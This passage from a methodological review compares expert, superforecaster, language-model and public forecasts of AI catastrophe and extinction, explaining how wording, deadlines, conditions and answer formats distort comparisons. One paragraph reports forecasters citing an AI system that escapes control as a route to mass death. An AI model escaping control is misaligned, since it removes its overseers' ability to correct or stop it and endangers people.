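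The institute also found that participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower risks. This is weak evidence that the lower figures are more accurate, because people with typical opinions have an advantage in guessing typical opinions, and someone who puts the risk at 50% is far from typical here. A better test is accuracy on questions with known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups performed about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. For *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the institute also brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to find out why they disagreed.

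Four months of discussion left the opinions of the study's experts and superforecasters largely unchanged. Because the two groups didn't converge, a review should record their final medians as two separate results, not as a consensus reached by pooling what they knew.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The same institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which falls between a survey and a tournament. Members answer new questions roughly every month and explain their answers in writing, but they don't spend months debating in teams. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and technologists. The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters, who qualified through earlier geopolitical tournaments, and a large group from the general public.

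Panel members sometimes have to predict each other's answers, and early on the institute misreported these predictions. It asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each of several scenarios as the best description of AI progress, but its write-up presented the answers as the probability of each scenario. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows why the two differ even for a perfect reasoner. If a member gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't, the member should predict a share of 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10%, or 17%. The institute corrected the wording but maintained that its main findings were unaffected.

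The ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, included direct questions about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives catastrophe forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

| Median chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
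|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, no scenario assumed | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts, no scenario assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, assuming slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, assuming rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' unconditional medians also appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The superforecasters' medians come from a Bloomberg article carried by the Greek site insider.gr. The article's expert figures match the institute's, which is reassuring, but a reviewer should still check the superforecasters' medians against the full report on the wave before pooling them.

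The institute says the risk is about five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. This is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is 12.5. Slowing AI down would not necessarily cut the risk to a fifth, because someone asked to imagine rapid progress may also imagine fiercer competition between companies and weaker regulation, which would add to the risk and might persist if progress slowed.

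The unconditional medians should fall between the slow and rapid ones, and they do. If those two scenarios were the only possibilities, the experts' medians would imply a chance of rapid progress of about 24% on the 2030 figures, 25% on the 2050 figures and 38% on the 2100 figures. A single consistent person's forecasts would imply the same chance each time. This is only a rough check of whether the answers are consistent, because medians can come from different people on different questions and many members presumably expected something between the two scenarios.

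Experts put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause at 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, or 15% by 2100 if progress is rapid. The institute also calculated how much of each expert's total risk came from AI. The median share was 67% under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress. Some experts who gave a high share thought AI was becoming so entangled with every other danger that they found it hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Those who gave a low share considered the other dangers substantial in their own right.

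Superforecasters are less worried than experts about an AI catastrophe, but they aren't less worried about AI harm in general. Their median forecast was a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts. Any AI catastrophe would also count as such an event, so dividing each group's median for a catastrophe by its median for such an event gives roughly the chance the group sees of a catastrophe by 2050 if such an event happens by then. That chance is about 1 in 30 for experts and 1 in 80 for superforecasters.

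In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. According to insider.gr, the routes to mass death that members mentioned included engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons, nuclear escalation and an AI system that escapes control. One participant thought the most likely routes would involve human decisions, with AI in a supporting role. Forecasters who are asked about catastrophes "caused by AI" must decide for themselves whether to count a war that came about this way.

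### Forecasts from language models, and other panels

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, in which four leading language models answer similar questions and the institute takes the median of their forecasts. On 10 September the median probability of an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, all higher than the human experts' medians. The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

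The models don't get tired, so researchers can ask them about many dates and levels of harm, including smaller losses for which the forecasts can be checked against later events. Harford thinks these forecasts might help us estimate the larger risks. But, as with Kauk's 241 models, the answers may repeat a shared opinion, so they belong in a separate column from the human ones. The figures also change, so a reviewer has to record the date of each one. In October, Harford reported a chance below 5% for 2050.

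Other panels use the word "catastrophe" for much smaller events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, 2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, used a threshold far below the death of a tenth of humanity. Comparing their probabilities directly with LEAP's would make the experts look much more pessimistic than they may be.

### Comparing 2022 with 2026

The tournament and the panel use the same definition of catastrophe and the same three dates, which is rare in this field. Between 2022 and 2026, the experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from 12% to 5%, while the superforecasters' rose from 2.13% to 2.4%. The experts seem to have moved most of the way towards the superforecasters' estimate, even though AI advanced enormously in those four years.

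But these are different experts. The tournament had only about 30 AI specialists, while the panel has hundreds of experts, including economists. A change in the mix can shift the median even if nobody changes their mind. If 60% of a group answers 12% and the rest answer 3%, the median is 12%, but it falls to 3% if the proportions are reversed. The earlier median is also imprecise because there were so few specialists in 2022. With 30 answers, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs from about the tenth-lowest answer to the tenth-highest.

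The procedures also differed. Tournament participants gave their final forecasts after months of discussion, while panel members answered as part of a regular survey. The superforecasters' median for 2030 rose from 0.01% in 2022 to 0.1% in 2026, even though the time remaining had fallen from eight years to less than five. That could be a real increase in concern, but both numbers are so small that it could also come from how different people round them.

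Asking the same people twice measures a change in the average answer much more precisely than asking two separate samples. If answers have a standard deviation of σ and *n* people answer each time, the standard error of the change in the mean is σ√(2/*n*) for separate samples. For the same people it is σ√(2(1 − ρ)/*n*), where ρ is the correlation between their first and second answers. With a standard deviation of 20 points, 300 people and a correlation of 0.9, the standard errors are about 1.6 points for separate samples and 0.5 points for the same people. A rise of 2 points would be hard to distinguish from chance with separate samples but clear with the same people.

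LEAP allows this kind of comparison, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that repeating questions to a consistent panel may help separate real updating from noise. The Forecasting Research Institute first repeated a LEAP question in the eighth wave, using one from 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) measures the change only among members who answered both times. Doing the same with the catastrophe question would show whether experts are becoming less worried, provided that the worried ones don't drop out at a different rate from the rest.

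Until then, the superforecasters' medians need the same caution as the experts'. Two different groups could produce figures as close as 2.13% and 2.4% even if many individuals had changed their minds in the meantime, so the similarity does not show that opinion is settled.

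## Gathering polls of the public

Pollsters usually ask the public to choose from a few phrases, such as "somewhat likely" or "moderate risk", rather than give a probability. They then report the percentage of people who chose each phrase. These percentages are not comparable to experts' forecasts, which are also percentages but estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe.

### What people were asked

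On 3 April 2023, the polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Critics objected to the order of the questions, since respondents had just read about AI overtaking human intelligence and about an open letter that warned of "profound risks". A few days later, YouGov ran a second poll that moved the letter to the end, added eight other possible causes of extinction, and let respondents say that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10% did. Again, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. AI ranked fifth of the nine causes, well behind nuclear weapons and world war at 66% each.

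But the word "concerned" is ambiguous. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, pointed out that someone might be reporting how probable they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Its own poll that month asked how likely AI was to cause extinction within a set number of years. Only 9% of US adults thought it at least "moderately likely" within 10 years, and 22% within 50. The most common answer was "not at all likely". When people had to pick the most likely cause of extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI, which ranked below the other four named threats.

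To check whether people were hiding their fears, Rethink Priorities also asked them what share of the population would call extinction within 10 years at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, slightly above the 9% who called it that themselves, so people were probably hiding little fear, if any.

The most widely quoted figure since then is from Yahoo/YouGov (2025), in which 53% of US adults thought it very or somewhat likely that AI "will destroy humanity" at some point in the future. The published tables show 20% answering very likely, 34% somewhat likely, 32% not very likely and 14% not likely at all (the first two add up to 53% before rounding). The tables have no "not sure" column for this question, so people without an opinion apparently had to choose one of these answers. On the question just before it, about AI's overall effect on humanity, 13% were not sure.

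The following summer, Jain (2026) reported a much lower figure in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, with 27% of registered voters saying humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Only 6% of all voters listed AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of voters thought extinction likely but left AI off that list. Only about 2% of voters, then, both thought extinction likely and listed AI. They make up roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, which is barely higher than the 6% of all voters who listed AI.

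Politico's poll, which Public First carried out in September 2026, used yet another scale. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% of US respondents thought advanced AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. A Russian news report, 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, reports that 15% saw a very small risk and 7% saw none. The remaining 15% presumably didn't know.

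The survey covered 12,407 people in the US, Canada, the UK, France, Germany and Spain. More than half in every country saw at least a moderate risk, and nearly two-thirds did in the US, France, the UK and Canada, according to Digi24, a Romanian news site. The country figures in the Russian report may be unreliable. It gives 50.8% as the share of Britons who see such risks, but Digi24's account shows that this is the share who want a pause in AI development.

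Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The gap between this figure and YouGov's 46% is weak evidence that fear has surged since 2023, because "could potentially threaten" is a far weaker claim than "will cause the end of". Many respondents may also have been thinking of human misuse, since 52% were more concerned about that than about AI agents acting on their own.

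| Poll | US sample | Outcome | Deadline | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | AI causes the end of the human race | None | 19% very, 27% somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | The same | None | 18% very, 28% somewhat concerned; 44% at least somewhat likely |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 adults | AI causes human extinction | 10 years; 50 years | 9%; 22% at least moderately likely |
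| Yahoo/YouGov, 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | AI will destroy humanity | None | 20% very, 34% somewhat likely |
| The Argument (Jain), 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity goes extinct because of AI | – | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First (The Express Tribune), 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Advanced AI destroys humanity | None | 17% almost certainly, 20% significant risk, 26% moderate risk |
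| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September 2026 | – | Future AI could threaten human survival | None | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |

Most of the variation in the table is probably due to differences between the questions. Read as a single series, the last four rows would show the public's fear halving in seven months and then more than doubling in three. The changes are much smaller when YouGov repeats one question. The share concerned about AI ending the human race was 46% in April 2023 and 43% in November, when YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults. It had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs, and was 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June (YouGov, 2025).

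### From words to numbers

The share of people who tell a poll that extinction from AI is at least "somewhat likely" depends on how probable each person thinks it is and on the lowest probability each would describe that way. If a hundred people all put the risk at 10%, the share would be 100% if they all consider a one-in-ten chance of extinction "somewhat likely", and 0% if they all reserve the word "likely" for things they expect to happen.

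The Yahoo/YouGov tables suggest that many people set a low bar for calling something "likely". In that poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would improve but never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. At least 24% of respondents must have called both likely, although the two come close to contradicting each other. Their answers do not conflict if "likely" means something like "could well happen". If it means more than 50%, these people were either confused or expecting an AI that is uncontrollable but no more intelligent than humans.

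Among respondents, 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, but only 47% thought its effect on humanity would be mostly negative. At least 6% therefore thought AI likely to destroy humanity without expecting a mostly negative effect. Those answers are strange if they were predicting destruction, but fairly sensible if they meant it was one of several possibilities. They may also have answered carelessly. None of these readings supports the headline that most Americans expect AI to destroy humanity.

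The Politico answers show how much the results depend on the translation. The values in the two right-hand columns below are invented, and many others would be just as defensible.

| Answer | Share of US adults | Low reading | High reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 17% | 90% | 95% |
| Significant risk | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| Moderate risk | 26% | 3% | 25% |
| Very small risk | 15% | 0.1% | 5% |
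| No risk | 7% | 0% | 0% |

If we leave out the people who gave none of these answers, the mean is 21% on the low reading and 39% on the high one. The middle respondent chose "moderate risk", so the median is the number we assign to that phrase, which is 3% on the low reading and 25% on the high one. The low median is below the 5% and 10% medians in the recent surveys of AI researchers, while the high one matches the median among the AI safety leaders at the 2026 summit.

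The 17% who answered "almost certainly" are harder to discount, because that phrase leaves less room for interpretation. On the low reading, they account for 18 of the mean's 21 points. If they meant what they said, the public's average is at least as high as that of AI researchers, whatever the other respondents meant. But if many of them chose the most dramatic option to express dislike of AI, the average could be far lower. We can't distinguish these possibilities from one multiple-choice answer.

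### When the public gives numbers

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the public sample put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 2%, well above the superforecasters' median but a little below the AI experts'. In the institute's 2026 panel, the public gave a 35% chance to a much smaller AI disaster, defined as at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts gave it 62%, and superforecasters gave it a higher chance than experts did.

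Whether the public is more worried than the experts depends on the question and on which experts are compared. Members of the public were more worried than superforecasters about extinction but much less worried about the smaller event. The 2% is also less reliable than it looks, because members of the public gave very different numbers when an experiment changed the answer format.

The public's 35% figure for a 50-death event is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the Yahoo/YouGov result. Anything that destroyed humanity would kill more than 50 people, so if most Americans put the chance of destruction above 50%, we would expect a higher figure, unless they think the danger lies mostly after 2050. The samples were different, but a simpler explanation seems to be that respondents used "likely" loosely.

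Researchers also sound alarmed when they answer in words. In the Cybernews survey, nearly 64% chose one of the two "plausible" answers, almost exactly the share of Americans who saw at least a moderate risk in the Politico poll. The questions are too different for the match to mean much, but the gap between the public's verbal answers and the researchers' estimates of 5% or 10% may partly reflect the answer format.

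### The news of September 2026

According to the SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), Public First began its fieldwork on 13 September, five days after an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the danger of AI and one day after the company's chief executive called for slower development. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which finished on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown.

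Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute in the US, thinks the Politico results fit the usual pattern of a technology panic: people have heard frightening stories but haven't yet felt the benefits. Digi24 quotes his prediction that experience will catch up with fear. The older polls are mixed evidence for this. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them, the opposite of what his view implies. But adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those over 65, and if they also used the tools more, age could explain some of the difference. By June 2025, 51% of weekly users expected AI to have a positive effect on society, compared with 26% of Americans overall.

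Answers to questions that pollsters had also asked before September mostly changed little. Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. Chance could easily produce a 3-point difference if the two samples were about the same size. The share who told Quinnipiac that AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), and was 53% at the end of September. General opinion of AI had become more negative well before the warnings and didn't get noticeably worse after them.

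Views on extinction could still have moved separately. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. A 2023 starting point is too early to isolate the effect of one month's news, and there is good reason to think much of the rise came before that news. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) found a similar increase on a broader question. The share of liberal Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in June 2026, three months before the warnings. Over the same period, that share fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, and the national figure was 52% in both years.

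To measure the effect of September properly, a pollster would need to have asked about extinction shortly before that month, then ask again with the same wording, answer options, question order and way of finding respondents. Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare, and Politico doesn't appear to have asked its question earlier. Repeating it now could show whether the 63% falls, but not how much it had risen. YouGov's question about the end of the human race is better suited because its results go back to 2023. With about 2,000 people in each poll, a change of more than 3 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

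Surveying the same people again would be better still. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) put some of its AI questions to a panel in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, so another round could compare the panel's new answers with those they gave before the warnings. Asking for a probability as well as a phrase would also help. After a month of hearing insiders describe a 10% chance of extinction as terrifying, someone may start to call 10% a "significant" risk instead of a "moderate" one. A poll that asked only for a phrase would record this as growing fear, even though the person's estimate hadn't changed.

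## Making differently worded questions comparable

The studies gathered so far report percentages that answer different questions. A reviewer can remove some of the differences with arithmetic. For others, the reviewer can only say that one number should be at least as large as another, and sometimes it is best to keep the answers separate. It helps to record five features of every question before comparing answers.

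| Feature | What to record | What a reviewer can do about differences |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Extinction, permanent disempowerment, or more than 10% of people dead | Use some outcomes as ceilings on others |
| Cause | AI in general, loss of control, misuse, or any cause | Treat the any-cause figure as a ceiling |
| Deadline | A year, a number of years, or none | Convert, by assuming how the risk is spread over time |
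| Condition | Anything respondents had to assume, such as rapid progress | Convert, if the condition's own probability is available |
| Answer format | Blank box, list of ranges, odds, shares of 100%, or words | Very little, without an experiment on similar people |

### Outcome and cause

Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so a consistent person's probability of extinction can't exceed their probability of extinction or disempowerment. But there is no reliable ratio for estimating one from the other. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 25% of their median for catastrophe by that date. Their ratio was 22% for 2050 and only 6% for 2030. Among superforecasters, it was 18% for 2100, 4% for 2050 and 1% for 2030. Because the ratio varies so much within each group, it can't be trusted to convert another group's catastrophe forecasts into extinction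 forecasts.

A single question can also mix outcomes. The AI Impacts surveys combine extinction and disempowerment in one question, and Katja Grace says in the AI Impacts FAQ that it isn't clear how much of the answer refers to literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the share is low, because some respondents wrote about other bad outcomes in their comments. A newspaper that shortens the result to "a 5% chance of extinction" leaves out disempowerment, which the researchers were also asked about.

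Questions about different causes can be compared in much the same way. The summit attendees' 25% for any cause is an upper limit on their figure for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel attributed about two-thirds of catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, and multiplying 25% by that share gives about 17%. But this applies one group's share to another group's total, and the share is of the risk of mass deaths, not of extinction or disempowerment. We therefore can't tell whether 17% is close to what the attendees think.

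Even the ceilings only bind a person who answers both questions, as the AI Impacts loss-of-control result showed.

### Deadline

Suppose the risk is the same every year. Then a probability *P* over *T* years becomes, over *T′* years,

*P′* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(*T′*/*T*).

The median answer to the AI Impacts question about the next 100 years was 5%. There are 74 years between the end of 2026 and the end of 2100, so if the annual risk is constant, the equivalent forecast for 2100 is 1 − 0.95^0.74, or about 3.7%. (Counting from the survey in 2023 gives 77 years and 3.9%.) Multiplying 5% by 0.74 also gives about 3.7% because the risk is small. With a forecast of 60%, the formula gives 49%, while multiplying gives 44%.

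This formula doesn't work for questions with no deadline. Any constant yearly risk, however small, adds up to certainty over unlimited time, so anyone who gives 5% for "ever" must expect the yearly risk to fall towards zero eventually. Perhaps they think humanity will either survive the arrival of advanced AI or not, and that the danger then passes. Their answer for any particular date should be no higher than 5%. Grace points out that AI Impacts assigned the question versions at random, so if the median for the next 100 years is 5%, the median for all time should be at least 5% too.

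The tournament and the later panel each asked about three dates, so their forecasts can be used to test the constant-risk assumption. The table below converts their median forecasts of an AI catastrophe into a yearly risk for each period, assuming no catastrophe has happened before the period starts. The conversion uses 8 years from the 2022 forecasts to the end of 2030, and 4.5 years from the 2026 forecasts.

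| Group | Until 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.0013% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.044% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.022% | 0.039% | 0.031% |
| Experts, 2026 | 0.067% | 0.086% | 0.062% |

If the assumption held, the three numbers in each row would be equal. The 2026 experts' numbers are fairly close to one another. For the 2022 superforecasters, the yearly risk rises by a factor of 29 after 2030 and then falls by about a fifth.

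Converting the 2022 superforecasters' median of 2.13% by 2100 to a 2030 figure gives 0.22%, which is 22 times their actual answer of 0.01%. The same procedure converts the 2026 experts' 5% by 2100 to 0.31% by 2030, almost exactly the 0.3% they gave. Converting from 2100 to 2050 works tolerably for both groups. It gives 0.77% for the superforecasters, who answered 0.73%, and 1.7% for the experts, who answered 2%.

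The most likely reason for the failure is that an AI catastrophe can't happen until sufficiently dangerous AI exists. In 2022 most superforecasters presumably thought such systems were well over eight years away. By 2026 they forecast a much smaller jump after 2030, which is consistent with AI having advanced a great deal in the meantime. But rounding very small medians could also explain part of the pattern.

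So it is reasonable to convert between two distant dates, but risky to convert a long-range forecast into one for the next few years. The 3.7% figure should be roughly right, since the conversion shortens the period by only a quarter. If anything, the figure is a bit low, because researchers who expect most of the danger around the arrival of advanced AI would place most of their 5% before 2100.

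Assuming a constant yearly risk is a poor way to extend a forecast by centuries. In the project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI, the sceptical group put the risk by 2100 at 0.1% and the concerned group put it at 25%, according to Ezra Karger in his interview with 80,000 Hours. At a constant yearly risk, these would grow to a little over 1% and more than 95% over 1,000 years, but the groups gave 30% and 40%. The 1,000-year question covered more outcomes, including AI causing the population to fall by half along with a large drop in wellbeing. That could explain why the sceptics' answer was higher than this calculation gives, but not why the concerned group's was lower, so the concerned group must expect the yearly risk to fall.

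### Condition

A forecast that assumes some condition *C* is one part of an unconditional forecast:

P(doom) = P(*C*) × P(doom | *C*) + P(not *C*) × P(doom | not *C*).

A reviewer needs all the terms on the right, preferably from the same people, but most surveys provide only one or two. For instance, answers to the AI Impacts question with five outcomes are conditional on high-level machine intelligence existing. If a respondent gives the worst outcome a 5% chance and such machines a 90% chance of ever existing, their unconditional estimate is 4.5%, plus whatever risk they see from weaker AI.

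A forecast date can also depend on a condition that is easy to miss. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 update on AI timelines, the median expert expected AGI in 2050. But that date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The implied chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40%, half of 80%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% is 50%. The experts' conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so they would reach an even overall chance in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying medians. A reviewer who compared the 2050 date with an unconditional date from another survey would make these experts seem to expect AGI several years earlier than they do.

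### Percentages and "1 in X"

The tournament's organisers also surveyed several hundred members of the public, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. When these people answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5%.

The organisers then went back to the same people with a list of about ten events and their known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time, respondents filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median answer for extinction from any cause was 1 in 15 million.

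The respondents' median for extinction from all causes fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. Their median for extinction from AI fell almost as far, from 2% to 1 in 30 million. Karger and the tournament's report both give these figures, but people who cite the experiment sometimes pair the 5% with the 1 in 30 million. In a world of 8 billion people, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and a 1-in-15-million chance to about 530.

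It is unclear which answer was closer to what people believed. Karger suspects that many people who give a low percentage don't distinguish between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He recalls that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, told an interviewer that she was an optimist about AI causing human extinction, and then put the chance at about 15%. If she meant that extinction was unlikely, 15% was a poor way to express that.

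But the examples may have led people to give probabilities that were too low. When the organisers removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several respondents chose the lowest one that remained. They may have meant "as unlikely as anything here", whatever the number. In that case, the 1 in 15 million partly reflects which examples the organisers chose.

Examples can also push answers up. During the interview, Karger asked his host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that someone in the US dies from a bee or wasp sting. Her first guess was below 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she raised it to 1 in 70,000, closer to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. This is only one guess, but researchers can test the method more widely by asking about rare events with known rates and seeing which format brings people closest to the truth. Karger described early results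 from such an experiment, with a few hundred participants, in which some formats produced more accurate answers than others. But a format that works for lightning deaths might not work for extinction, which has no record to check answers against.

The original experiment also changed the examples and the use of odds at the same time. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament proposed separating the two by showing some people the same rare events as percentages and others a list of fairly common events as odds. This would be cheap to run and would show whether the odds format alone has much effect.

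### Would researchers' answers collapse too?

As of Karger's 2024 interview, nobody had tried the experiment on superforecasters or domain experts. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in both groups, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still matter. If the public's answers fall by a factor of nearly a million and the experts' by a factor of 10,000, the critic argued, the experts' 3% is still worthless as a guide to policy.

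Grace disputes the suggestion that AI researchers who answer 5% really mean a tiny probability. She argues that someone whose true estimate is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally choose 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5%. Many researchers also gave 10% or 50%, and these can't all be failed attempts to express a tiny probability. She grants that many of the 0% and 1% answers might be better expressed as small fractions of a percent, but correcting them would not change the median and would barely change the mean.

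She also argues that thinking about the subject for longer should expose people to other rare events and lower their estimates. Yet researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave numbers similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who hadn't. She adds that, as far as she knows, the collapse has been seen only once, and that the lower answers aren't necessarily more reliable.

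The point about whole numbers is weaker than it looks, because the public did what Grace finds hard to imagine. They gave a median of 5% for extinction, and the same people then gave 1 in 15 million. Self-selection weakens the argument about longer thought. Her best evidence is the high answers, since a researcher who writes 50% is plainly not trying to say "negligible", and nearly half of the 2023 sample gave at least 10%.

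The effect is probably far smaller on researchers than on the public, but the evidence doesn't establish this. AI Impacts already assigns different versions of its questions at random, so it could test this by adding a "1 in X" version, with and without examples.

Anchors may influence even experts. The tournament's background material on AI extinction listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. The AI experts finished at 3%. The superforecasters had the same list and finished at 0.38%, so it can't have determined anyone's answer, but it may have kept some experts' estimates closer to those listed.

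### All tasks or all jobs

AI researchers' forecasts of when machines will overtake humans vary by decades with the wording of the question. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, would exist, and asked others when every occupation would be fully automatable. The combined forecast reached a 50% probability in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for the occupations question.

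A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task could do every job. The date for jobs should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. In 2022 the gap had been 104 years. Both groups were supposed to consider what would be technically possible and ignore whether employers would adopt it. Perhaps people also think about laws and customers when they imagine a surgeon or a judge losing their job, but not when they imagine a "task". The jobs group had also first answered questions about particular occupations, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated, so they had just been thinking about the jobs that are hardest to automate.

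The way a question asks for a date has a smaller framing effect. Some respondents give the probability that a milestone will arrive within a fixed number of years, while others give the year by which it will reach a fixed probability. Answers to the fixed-years version tend to imply later dates. AI Impacts uses both versions in every survey and combines the answers, which is sensible, though the average is not necessarily closer to the truth than either version alone.

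Question wording affects forecasts of AI catastrophe that are built in stages. Suppose a reviewer wants the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and starts with the chance that machines surpass humans by then. Researchers put that chance well above 50% when asked about tasks but below 50% when asked about jobs. The final estimate will therefore depend on which question the reviewer uses, even if everyone agrees about how dangerous such machines would be.

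The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 definition of AGI is an improvement because it links tasks to occupations. It requires AI to handle at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, so forecasters no longer have to decide for themselves how many tasks make a job. But the definition leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost up to five times as much as a human, so its forecast dates still can't be compared directly with those for either AI Impacts definition.

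### Answers that must add up to 100%

In 2023, researchers gave the worst of five outcomes a mean probability of 9% when they had to divide 100% among all five, and gave extinction or disempowerment a mean of 16.2% when the question asked about it alone. Having to divide the total may have lowered the first figure. People who are unsure often spread their probability evenly over the options they see, which psychologists call partition dependence.

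Someone with no idea might answer 50% when asked whether an event will happen, but put 20% in each of five boxes. As an illustration, if about a quarter of researchers answered like that, it would account for the whole 7-point gap between the means. Other explanations are possible. For example, some respondents may have put a mild form of disempowerment in the "on balance bad" box, which is one of the five.

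It is better to report both means, and say which question format produced each, than to scale one to match the other. Scaling can't correct for the difference between formats, because the people who spread their answers evenly are mixed in with people who had a definite view.

### A probability and a greatest worry

The result that is hardest to compare with the others comes from a University College London survey run in June and July 2024. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from researchers who had posted AI-related preprints. They criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and argue that asking for probabilities conceals how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. Their survey instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

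The question was open-ended, and 3,718 people answered it. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories. About 126 people (3.4%) gave answers in the existential risk category. Malicious use was the most common category, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

O'Donovan and colleagues call this a corrective to the attention that existential risk receives, and it is a useful one for anyone who thinks AI researchers worry mostly about extinction. But it doesn't contradict a median probability of 5%, because each person could name only one greatest worry. If a hundred researchers all thought there was a 5% chance of extinction and a 95% chance of widespread fraud, and all named fraud, the survey would find that 0% were most worried about extinction.

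An open question also favours risks that are already on people's minds. Rethink Priorities makes this point about polls by the Existential Risk Observatory, which asked people in the US and the Netherlands to write down the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100. About 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch included AI. Open answers exclude people who would rate a risk highly if it were mentioned but wouldn't think of it themselves. They have the advantage of also excluding people who have never heard of the risk and would tick it only because it is on a list.

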